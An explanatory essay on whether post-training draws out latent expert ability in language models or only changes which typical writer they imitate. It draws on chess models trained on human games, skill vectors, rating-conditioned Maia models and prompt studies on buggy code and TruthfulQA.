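# Whether post-training brings out latent expert ability in language models or only shifts which typical human they imitate

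## The two views and what each predicts

Developers build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text that people have written. The result is called a base model. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and follows instructions. Researchers disagree about what post-training does. On the average-persona view, a base model imitates typical writers, and post-training only changes which typical writer it imitates. On the elicitation view, the base model already has expert abilities that it does not show by default, and post-training brings them out. The answer bears on how far a model can outperform the people whose writing and judgements it learned from.

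### How developers train a language model

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a word. Given the opening of a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If three in ten writers continue a sentence with a popular mistake, and nothing earlier in the text distinguishes them from the other seven, the model minimizes its penalty by giving the mistake a probability of 30%.

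A program generates text by sampling from the model. It picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the pick is by changing each probability p to a value proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier tokens, and near zero the program almost always picks the most probable one.

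Post-training mainly takes two forms. Fine-tuning on examples continues the prediction training on a much smaller set of dialogues, with answers that hired writers composed, so it is still imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second network that learns from raters' comparisons to predict which answers they prefer and then scores answers in bulk. Whoever supplies the example answers, labels or ratings is the model's supervisor.

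### The case for an average persona

Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and head of AI at Tesla, expressed the average-persona view in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. Karpathy wrote that people who consult an AI are consulting "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler". Data labelers are the people whom developers pay to write and rate example answers. When someone suggested asking an AI how to run a government, Karpathy replied that they might as well pay "Mary from Ohio" ten dollars to research the question for half an hour, provided she followed the developer's 100-page manual for such questions. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* includes more of this reply.

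Karpathy's view allows for expert labelers. Developers hire physicians for medical questions and leading mathematicians for mathematical ones, and the model needs only enough of their answers to learn how a professional responds. Karpathy thought this does not guarantee expert-level answers, because the model may lack the knowledge or reasoning behind the professional manner. He also thought models usually answer better than the average internet user. The strong version of the view is therefore that a model can at best match its labelers.

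Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue for a similar limit on more theoretical grounds. They grant that imitation reproduces many human skills to a competent level, but doubt that it can surpass people on many important tasks by itself. They also argue that when an expert rates a proposed answer before anyone has tried it, the model cannot discover a strategy the expert undervalues, because that strategy scores badly even if it would have worked well. As a historical example, a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People had to run experiments to move beyond either kind of explanation.

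### The case for elicitation

Much of the case for elicitation starts from the difference between predicting text and writing it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, pointed out that predicting a writer can take more intelligence than being one. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to it. The person who made the page could easily pick the primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor each number to predict its primes. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a paper only have to report what they observed, while a model has to predict it. Predicting human mistakes can also take more ability than making them. An actress who can work out exactly which errors a person will make, and then performs them, need not be as error-prone as that person.

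One commenter on the essay objected that the task of being a human has no upper limit either, so comparing its difficulty with that of prediction proves little. Others defended a more modest reading, that the prediction task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That reading seems sound, but training may never reach the level the task would reward, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that GPT-4 was still less intelligent than a human in many ways. And while a model is imitating a person who makes errors, readers see only the errors, not any greater ability behind them. The argument gives a reason to expect hidden ability in a good predictor, but no method for bringing it out.

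In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever proposed asking a good enough model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of ordinary people. He granted that a system that learns to predict people looks as if it could only copy them, but argued that predicting them well requires a grasp of the thoughts and ideas behind their behaviour. From these, a model could extrapolate to someone with a different mix of characteristics. He expected this to work to a decent degree, though not indefinitely.

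A plainer version of the latent-ability view is common among developers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of code. A base model that can write good code often writes something worse, because its pre-training data contains both good and bad code and good code is not always the most likely continuation. On this view, post-training brings out an existing ability to write good code more than it teaches a new one. The superficial alignment hypothesis is broader, holding that almost all knowledge and ability comes from pre-training and that post-training mainly selects a format and style. Marks and colleagues say it is very poorly understood how far post-training only elicits existing abilities.

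### Teaching as a third possibility

Post-training might also teach the model an ability that the base model lacked. Silver and Sutton hope for this. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through trial and error against a formal proving system. A proof that passes the system's check is correct whether or not a human rater would approve of it.

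Sutton doubts that language models are a good starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel suggested to him that a model that imitates well gets some hard problems right some of the time, and that reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Sutton disagreed, arguing that text prediction contains no standard for a right answer, so the starting point can't be knowledge about anything. He allowed that mathematics is different because the system can have the goal of finding a proof. Patel's description looks right at least for mathematics.

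Elicitation can be hard to distinguish from teaching. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the post-trained model solves it every time, some would say the ability was latent all along, and others would say that training created it. A usable definition has to specify how much prompting or training is allowed when testing for a latent ability. Here, an ability counts as latent if the model shows it under some suitable prompt or after very little training.

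### A formula for both views

One simplified formula accommodates both views. Let w stand for a writer who might have produced the text:

p(answer | question) = Σ_w p(w | question) × p(answer | question, w)

To get the model's probability for an answer, multiply two factors for each writer and add up the results over all writers. The first factor is the writer's weight, which is the probability, given the question, that this writer is the one answering. The second is the probability that this writer would give that answer.

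In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small network to predict articles from an invented encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. The training data consisted of 10,000 articles, each containing ten propositions by a single author, with no information about who wrote them. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify an author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the output was A-type.

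An example with invented numbers shows how post-training might affect the two factors. Suppose a tenth of the writers who would take up a certain kind of question are experts, who are right 90% of the time, and the rest are laypeople, who are right 20% of the time. A base model that imitates this population faithfully is right 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27% of the time. Suppose the model is then fine-tuned on correct answers, and each one acts as evidence about who is writing. By Bayes' rule, a writer's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that this writer would have given that answer. One correct example raises the experts' share from 10% to 33%, a second raises it to 69% and a third to 91%. The model is then right about 84% of the time, although neither group has become more accurate. Further examples can push the model's accuracy towards 90% but never past it,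 unless training also teaches the model by changing the second factor, which is what the experts can do.

Marks and colleagues describe this picture of fine-tuning as Bayesian updating and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence. The formula holds for any way of sorting text by writer, but it is doubtful that a network contains anything like a list of writers with fixed levels of skill. Andreas notes that training data also includes text with no particular intention behind it and text from automated processes. A model also doesn't settle on a writer at the outset, since every sampled token adds evidence about who is writing. The second factor in the formula is only the model's estimate of what a writer would answer, so a network that cannot do long division may reproduce a professor's tone perfectly and still get the quotient wrong.

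Under the formula, the two views share most of their mechanism. Shifting the persona may be how expert ability comes out. In the invented example, only the weights changed, and accuracy tripled. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about the ceiling, which is the skill of the best writer that training or prompting can reach. Karpathy would put it at the labelers' level. Sutskever would put it higher, because his list of writers includes people who have never lived.

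### Three senses of "average"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "average", which can mean a blend of all writers' answers, pooled in fixed proportions. Such a blend matches no single writer and can be better than any of them. Suppose the base model that is right 27% of the time spreads the other 73% evenly over ten wrong answers, at 7.3% each. If every answer is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises accuracy from 27% to 58%, and lowering it to 0.25 raises accuracy to 95%. Near zero, the model is right every time, although the experts in the pool err one time in ten. Researchers call it transcendence when a model scores higher than everyone whose data it was trained on, and here it requires no latent ability beyond that of the experts. Lowering the temperature fails when people make the same mistake. If the whole 73% share one misconception, a temperature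 near zero makes the model wrong every time.

"Average" can also mean one typical writer. Sampling at a temperature of 1 comes closer to this, because a good predictor keeps each document consistent with a single author. About a third of the articles from Andreas's network were purely A-type and another third purely B-type, much as in the training data. A typical writer doesn't benefit from errors cancelling out. Karpathy's phrase mixes the two senses, since a mashup is a blend and an average labeler is a person.

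A model's answers can also be average in the sense that they are a blend that the context reweights, as the formula describes. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that people on the internet most often answer wrongly. With a generic prompt, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones, as expected if they had become better at predicting popular errors. Truthful answers rose from roughly 38% to 58% after a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained any facts about the test questions. Being average in this sense is hardly a criticism, because the right context could put nearly all of the weight on experts.

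### Predictions to test

The two views predict different answers to four questions that experiments can address. Teaching has its own column because teaching a model new abilities can produce the same final score as eliciting abilities it already has.

| Question | Average persona | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much training does a gain need? | Little, and the gain is small | Little, and the gain can be large | Much, and more for harder skills |
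| Do cues that suggest an expert help? | They change the style more than the accuracy | They recover much of what post-training adds | They do not help where the ability is missing |
| Can the model beat its best source? | Only by cancelling out errors | Yes, if pre-training captured more than any one writer shows | Yes, if it learns from results |
| Can the model beat its supervisor? | No, it settles near the supervisor's level | Yes, the supervisor only has to point at the ability | Yes, if something other than the supervisor checks the answers |

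A small gain from a little training is weak evidence for elicitation. In the invented case, three examples were enough to shift the persona, and shifting it from a careless layperson to a careful one might take just as few. A large gain from a handful of examples is stronger evidence, because so few examples can hardly contain the skill.

If an expert cue raises a model's accuracy on questions that the cue contains no information about, the model already had the ability. A cue that fails is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because some other wording might have worked. The Professor Smith prompt still left 42% of the questions without a truthful answer, and we can't tell from that figure alone whether the model lacked the knowledge or the prompt was poor.

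Tests of whether a model can beat its best source should use questions where averaging people's answers cannot help, either because people share the same error or because nobody has written down the answer. On other questions, a high score may come from averaging, as in the low-temperature example.

A rater may recognise a good answer that she could not have written, so a model trained on ratings could write better than its raters even if their judgement limits how good it can get. Training on labels provides a cleaner test. A supervisor might, for example, label 70% of the examples correctly. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, the writer who best fits the labels is a copy of the supervisor, mistakes included, and Bayes' rule shifts weight to that writer. If the mistakes look like noise, no writer predicts them, and the best fit is a writer who gives the correct labels.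 The elicitation view therefore predicts that models will outperform supervisors whose errors are erratic, but will have much more trouble outperforming those who are consistently wrong about the same things.

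## Chess models trained on human games

Chess allows an unusually direct test of whether an imitator can beat its best source, because a rating can measure both the people who produced the training data and the model that learned from it. Lichess, a free chess server, publishes its players' games as text together with each player's rating. Ratings predict results. In the Elo system, a player rated A who meets an opponent rated B should score an average of

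1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players score 50% against each other, and a lead of 200 points is worth a score of 76%. Lichess uses a related system, Glicko-2, which also estimates how uncertain each rating is. Ratings from different systems don't convert exactly, which complicates comparisons between studies. Chess engines such as Stockfish, which search many moves ahead, can also grade individual moves.

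A game record is a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and a language model can learn to predict it like any other text. A model trained only on these records is a small base model, so its strength shows how well it can play by imitation alone.

### The best a faithful imitator can do

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave transcendence a formal definition and worked out conditions under which it can happen. They call every source of data an expert, however weak. Each of the k experts is a function f_i that gives the probability of each answer y to a question x. In chess, x is the game so far and y is the next move. A reward function scores every answer, and R(f_i) is the average reward that expert i earns over the test questions. In this notation, transcendence means that

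R(model) > max_i R(f_i)

where the right-hand side is the best expert's average reward.

Their Proposition 1 is a negative result. It assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. The model's probabilities then equal the average of the experts' probabilities:

model(y | x) = (1/k) × Σ_i f_i(y | x)

Sampling from this mixture is the same as choosing an expert at random for each question and copying that expert's answer. The model's average reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards:

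R(model) = (1/k) × Σ_i R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i)

The model's reward is the average of the players' rewards, so it cannot exceed the strongest player's. If three players earn average rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the model earns 0.5, which is more than the weakest player earns but less than the strongest.

This theorem formalizes the average-persona view, but it holds only if the model samples at a temperature of 1 and each expert's chance of answering is the same for every question. If either assumption fails, the model can outperform the experts.

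### How low temperature takes a vote

If 100 writers answer a question, and 40 answer correctly, 35 make one error and 25 make another, a model that reproduces these proportions is right 40% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1. A program that always takes the model's top choice is right every time, because the correct answer is the most common one, even without a majority. If every question splits this way, with different writers going wrong each time, each writer scores 40% and the model's top choices score 100%. When the most common answer has only a narrow lead, the temperature has to be quite low to get this benefit. In this example, the model is right only 46% of the time at 0.5 and 79% of the time at 0.1.

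Suppose that 45 of the writers share one error and 15 make the other, while 40 are right as before. At a temperature of 1, the model is still right 40% of the time. At 0.1 this falls to 24%, and near zero the model is always wrong. Low-temperature sampling therefore fails when a shared error is more common than the correct answer, even if most writers don't make that error.

By Proposition 2, sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when the model's top choices would beat that expert. This is because sampling turns into taking the top choice as the temperature falls towards zero, so the reward approaches the top choice's reward. By Proposition 3, a model can beat the expert even if it learned from only that one. For example, if a player finds the best move 70% of the time and otherwise moves at random, the random moves are spread over all the legal ones, so the model's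 top choice is always the best move.

The chess models in this study predict game records one character at a time, so the vote takes place at each character and the most popular move can lose. Suppose the 40 correct players move the queen, which the record abbreviates to Q, while the other 60 are split between two wrong knight moves, which both begin with N. N wins the first vote by 60 to 40, even though the correct move is more popular than either knight move.

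### Three models with capped ratings

Zhang and colleagues took their data from the roughly one billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three models of about 50 million parameters each, on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training text contained moves and results but no ratings, rules or board positions, so each model had to work out where the pieces were from the moves. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, whose Lichess ratings they had estimated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

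At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as expected from Proposition 1. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues put the rating of the model with a cap of 1000 at roughly 1450. By the Elo formula, a player with that rating should score about 93% against one rated 1000. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it.

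The researchers then compared the moves that the 1000-capped model made at near-zero temperature with those it would have made at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model's move matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players make mostly acceptable moves with occasional blunders, and that they don't all blunder in the same positions. Choosing the most likely move therefore removes many of the blunders. It doesn't make the model an expert, since its moves still differ from Stockfish's first choice in about seven positions out of ten.

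Describing the model's choice of move as a vote also leaves out part of what the network does. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind the earlier imitation models called Maia, points out that the vast majority of positions in real games occur only once. After the opening, the model therefore usually has to predict what a crowd of players would do in a position that nobody in the data has reached. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes every expert answers every question, which isn't the case in their experiment. They found that the network's internal states group positions partly by which side is winning, and this kind of shared structure would let it generalize from one game to another. So even the simplest route to transcendence depends on the network having learned something about chess, as well as on players' errors cancelling out.

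Maia had shown the same effect earlier. In *Transcendence*, a blog post that accompanied the study, Zhang and Malach (2024) write that their main inspiration was the weakest Maia model, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500. Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, had already offered the same explanation in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, where they wrote that playing this model is more like facing a committee of 1100-rated players than one of them. Outside chess, Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved the answers of several language models on a reading-comprehension test.

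### Why the third model stopped at its cap

Zhang and colleagues think the 1500-capped model failed to transcend because its data was less diverse. They measured diversity as the entropy of players' moves in the same position, divided by the highest entropy possible for that number of legal moves. The result ranges from 0, when everyone plays the same move, to 1, when players choose every legal move equally often. Diversity was highest in the data capped at 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500. In their interpretation, a 1000-rated player is much like a 1500-rated player with noise added, but a 1500-rated player is not a noisy 2000-rated player. Players at 1500 would then lack some knowledge as a group, so a vote among them could not supply it.

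The evidence for this explanation is thin. It rests on three models, and the diversity measure covers only positions that occur more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. All three models also ended up near 1500, possibly because these networks could not learn to play much better than that from this much training. Anderson and colleagues report that all nine Maia models, including the one trained on players rated around 1900, play above the level of their training data. If so, averaging can still help well above 1500.

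Network size can't be the whole explanation. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) reports games between a newer, larger chess model and two smaller networks of equal size, the 1500-capped model and one by the researcher Adam Karvonen that had learned from stronger players. The larger model scored 89% against the 1500-capped model and 72% against Karvonen's, which puts Karvonen's about 200 rating points above the 1500-capped model. However, Karvonen's network had also trained on about five times as many characters, so the difference could come from better data, longer training or both.

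*Chessformer* (2026) describes a network trained on games generated by an earlier version of Leela Chess Zero, a program that taught itself chess through reinforcement learning. The new network surpassed the one that generated its training games. Its developers had also changed the network's design, so the improvement may not have come from errors in those games cancelling out.

### Errors that people share

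Human chess players share errors. Anderson and colleagues describe a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move, b6, which Maia's models predict people stop playing at a rating of around 1500. The move is popular among players below that level, so a vote among them could well choose it. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time, which would be much harder if blunders were random.

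Language models show the same limit when they estimate quantities. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) compared ways of getting numerical estimates from a model and found that pooling many sampled estimates was consistently among the most accurate methods, ahead of taking the single most likely answer. Pooling also gave the best forecasts of Kamala Harris's vote share in each US state in 2024. But those forecasts still leaned towards the Democrats overall, and drawing more samples would not remove a lean that most samples share.

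Where the majority is wrong, a model can only do better by giving more weight to the minority who are right.

### Choosing the right specialist

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an imitator can outperform all of its sources. In denoising, the sources' independent errors cancel out. In selection, the imitator relies on different sources for different questions. In generalization, it combines what several sources know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

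Selection works even at a temperature of 1. If a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, each averages 60% on a test split equally between the two fields. A model that gives them equal weight on every question also scores 60%. But lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that predicts text well should give more weight to the lawyer's answer on a legal question. If it gives the relevant specialist 90% of the weight, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%.

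This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Here the likelihood depends on the question, and Zhang and colleagues noted that transcendence might be possible in that case. In the formula for both views, the first factor, p(w | question), is now larger for whichever writer is better on that question. The model scores 84% on law, below the lawyer's 90%, and beats both specialists only on a test that covers both fields. Selection therefore produces breadth rather than greater depth in any one subject. If people wrote mostly about the field they didn't understand, a 10:90 weighting would reduce the model's accuracy to 36%.

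For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that transcendence by selection requires

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is an expert's average reward on a question, g is the probability that this expert is the one who answers it, and E stands for the average over test questions. In words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to be the likelier one to write about it. The example satisfies the condition, since the product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 on every question. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were right 90% of the time in both fields and the cryptographer 30%, giving the lawyer nine tenths of the weight would satisfy it too, but the model would score 84% and the lawyer 90%.

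### Tests with invented facts

To test the three routes, Abreu and colleagues built a network of facts about fictional people, places and things, so that the facts could not be in any model's pretraining data. They simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones, and had each write paragraphs listing facts. They then trained language models on the paragraphs and had them complete sentences about the facts.

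The denoising test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and experts who made independent errors. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert better knowledge of some clusters than of others. Each expert was right about only 1% or 10% of all the facts. A setting called α controlled how closely experts kept to what they knew. At α = 1, an expert who was right about 70% of a cluster would mention any given fact in it with a probability of 70%, and lower values made experts write more about things they had wrong. The researchers tried values between 0.8 and 1. The model's accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect.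 Voting may also have contributed to these scores, since the researchers created false beliefs by replacing one name with another, and experts who were wrong about the same fact need not have made the same error.

Generalization was much harder. If one expert knows that Mira Tal wrote a certain book and another knows that she was born in Keth, neither can say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge. They then tested it on two-step questions that required combining facts from different experts. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as giving the most common answer of the right type. Varying the phrasing of the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly,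 so the difficulty was in combining them.

Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate name before answering. Abreu and colleagues observe that writing down "Mira Tal" turns a problem of generalization into one of selection, because different experts know the two halves of the answer. This matters for Sutskever's proposal to ask a model what an imaginary person of great insight would do. Such a person would have to combine knowledge that no single real writer has, and combining knowledge this way is the least reliable of the three routes here, at least for small models that don't write out their steps.

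Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of skills that no source has out of their framework, so none of the routes covers it. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe their chess result as the removal of errors and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond what a human expert could find.

### Adding a skill vector

A single chess model can also give more weight to stronger players if it can infer the players' skill from their moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter network on 16 million Lichess games. The text contained no ratings, but an estimate of the players' skill would help to predict their next moves. Karvonen looked for such an estimate with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal state. The probe distinguished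 players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on an untrained network with random parameters reached 69.3%.

Karvonen then tested whether changing this estimate would change the play. He averaged the network's internal state across 2,000 games between strong players and across 2,000 games between weak ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a list of numbers called a skill vector. Adding it to the network's internal state should make it predict moves as if stronger players were playing, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The vector is the same in every position, so it can't contain the right move for any of them.

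The network played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, which has an Elo rating of about 1300. In half the conditions, the games began after 20 random moves. The win rates count a draw as half a win.

| Start of the game | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

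By the Elo formula, adding the vector raised the model's rating by about 23 points in normal games and about 230 points after a random opening. Subtracting it in normal games lowered the rating by roughly 490 points.

Karvonen's explanation for the large gain is that random moves look like the moves of weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. After such an opening, a good predictor should predict more bad moves, and so it plays badly. In the formula for both views, the opening shifted weight to weak writers, and the vector shifted some of it back. The network already had the ability to play better, but the context suppressed it. Developers who tested the network only after random openings would have badly underestimated that ability.

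The small gain in normal games shows the limit of the method. The average rating in the training data was 1690, which Karvonen puts above the network's own capability, so the network was probably already playing about as well as it could. The vector can change which players the network imitates, but it can't make the network predict a strong player's moves any better than it learned to in training. Even after random openings, the vector only brought the network back towards its default strength in ordinary games. Some of the remaining gap may come from the openings themselves, since 20 random moves can leave one side in a losing position.

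The gain after random openings was smaller for a version of the network with half as many layers, which went from 15.7% to 31.3%. Karvonen suggests that the larger network may have had more latent ability to restore.

### Models with a rating setting

Newer chess models take a rating as an input, so researchers can change the skill of the imitated player without constructing a vector. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied one of these models, Maia-2, in *Playing Dumb*. They collected more than a million positions in which the model's top choice is a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones. In these positions, Maia-2 predicts that weak players tend to make the same mistake, so lowering the temperature at the lowest setting makes the model choose the blunder more often.

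The researchers tested whether the low setting removes knowledge from the network or only changes how the network uses it. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly varied between rating settings. The network therefore usually contained the information needed to avoid the blunder when it chose that move.

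Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move and holds about 8% of the parameters. They trained a separate copy for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the retrained model chose the best move in 82.8% of positions, up from 14.4%.

The evidence makes a good case that the knowledge was latent rather than taught by this training. The correct answers were moves that Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting, and a last layer trained only on internal states from that setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. Strengthening internal features linked to the relevant concept, without retraining the model, raised accuracy to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it to only 16.3%.

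Layers trained for a single concept don't make the model stronger in general. In all but the lowest rating band, they did worse on average than the original on positions about other concepts, so someone has to know which concept matters. The test was also designed to include only positions that the model could already solve at a higher setting.

Low-skill play may also involve less computation of some kinds. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) disabled parts of the successor model, Maia-3, one at a time and measured how much each affected the model's preference for a given move. As the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, the parts that mattered shifted deeper into the network. The shift was largest for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, at 0.88 of a layer in the eight-layer network. This is compatible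 with Jiao and colleagues' findings, since their concepts describe the current board, not the consequences of a plan several moves long.

A rating setting might also let users request more skill than any player in the data has. Zhang and colleagues mention a precedent from reinforcement learning, the Decision Transformer, which takes the desired score as an input and can outperform its best training example when that score is high enough. In chess, however, most of the available results come from requests for weak play. They suggest that a cue works only if training has linked it to skill. *UniMaia* (2026) describes a chess model that accepts written instructions. Its training data contained no ratings below 600, and it partly reverts to stronger play when users request ratings far below that.

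One version of Badanin's model follows written descriptions of a playing style, and its training descriptions all came from games by players rated 2200 or higher. Asking this version for strong or weak play made no measurable difference. Its rating stayed within the margin of error of its usual 1794 even when it was told to "play badly on purpose." But its rating fell to 1637 when a prompt described specific bad habits, such as bringing the queen out early and pushing random pawns.

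Badanin also fine-tuned versions of the model on the games of 14 elite players, including Garry Kasparov and Hikaru Nakamura. For 13 of the players, fine-tuning improved predictions of their moves in new games, by up to 3.2 percentage points. But the models' ratings stayed within 40 points of the original 1890, far below those of the players they imitated. Nakamura's version, which came closest to its player, lost the most strength and fell to 1850. The ratings stayed stable partly because Badanin deliberately chose a training method that kept them within 75 points of where they started. But none of the alternative methods with a reported rating made the model stronger. This fits Karpathy's worry that a model may learn a professional's manner without the knowledge behind it.

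## Prompts that suggest a skilled or unskilled writer

Careless text in a prompt should lead a language model to predict more careless text, just as random opening moves led Karvonen's chess network to predict weak play. Early tests on code and factual questions found this effect. Many people have since tried the reverse, telling models that they are experts, but this has mostly failed on questions with a right answer.

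### Buggy code

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex, a family of OpenAI models made by further training GPT to predict public code from GitHub. They used 158 short programming problems with automatic tests for correctness. In one condition, they placed three other problems with correct solutions before each problem. In another, the three solutions contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early. A third condition had no solved problems.

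Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained buggy solutions than when it contained correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. Adding a comment with an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Correct examples also improved its performance compared with no examples. They may have helped partly by showing what a solution should look like, though the buggy examples showed that too.

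Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex could write better code than it wrote when prompted with buggy examples. They doubted that the buggy examples lowered its performance much just by being unusual, since GitHub contains plenty of code with similar bugs.

Later studies found large drops in performance that are harder to interpret. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes a test in which the unfinished program itself contains the potential bug. Four models solved 41–55% of the tasks at the first attempt when the opening lines were clean, but only 0.5–3% when those lines contained a potential bug. However, a model that overlooked the bug and continued like a competent programmer would also fail, because the finished program would still contain it. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the models were imitating careless programmers.

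*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on bug-prone code, where programmers had made mistakes in the past. GPT-4 completed 12% of this code correctly, compared with 30% of ordinary code. The lower rate may only reflect harder code, but 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, which suggests imitation or memorization.

### Popular myths and Professor Smith

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the test of popular misconceptions that Andreas discusses. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, then a base model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest version answered that you smash a mirror. GPT-3 did well on control questions that differed by a few words and didn't involve a myth, so the wording was probably not the main problem.

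They also tried several prompts on the largest model. An answer counts as true on the test if it contains nothing false, even if it says nothing useful, so they scored informativeness as well.

| Text before the question | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Six ordinary questions with sensible answers (the default) | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| The same six, presented as Professor Smith's answers | 58.1% | 21.4% |
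| Three questions with a conspiracy theorist's answers | 12.5% | 10.9% |

The professor prompt looks much less impressive in the right-hand column. It said that Professor Smith was instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and the test counts that reply as true. True but uninformative answers rose from about 2% to 37%, which accounts for roughly nine tenths of the improvement over the default prompt. The default score, which is lower here than the 38% in Andreas's account, is also low partly because, for about half of the test, Lin and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly with the default prompt.

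The professor prompt made GPT-3 far more cautious but only slightly better at giving correct information. The conspiracy theorist prompt had a larger effect on correctness, cutting true and informative answers by two fifths. However, the default prompt already contained sensible answers, so it was not a neutral baseline.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested that such cues work across topics because reliable sources share features such as a formal style. A model can therefore learn to treat these sources as a group and predict that one that is right about vaccines will be right about the climate too. The researchers tested this on small networks trained on invented arithmetic, where every operator had a true and a false meaning. The networks could extend a source's truthfulness to new operators only if the training data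 contained a group of consistently truthful sources.

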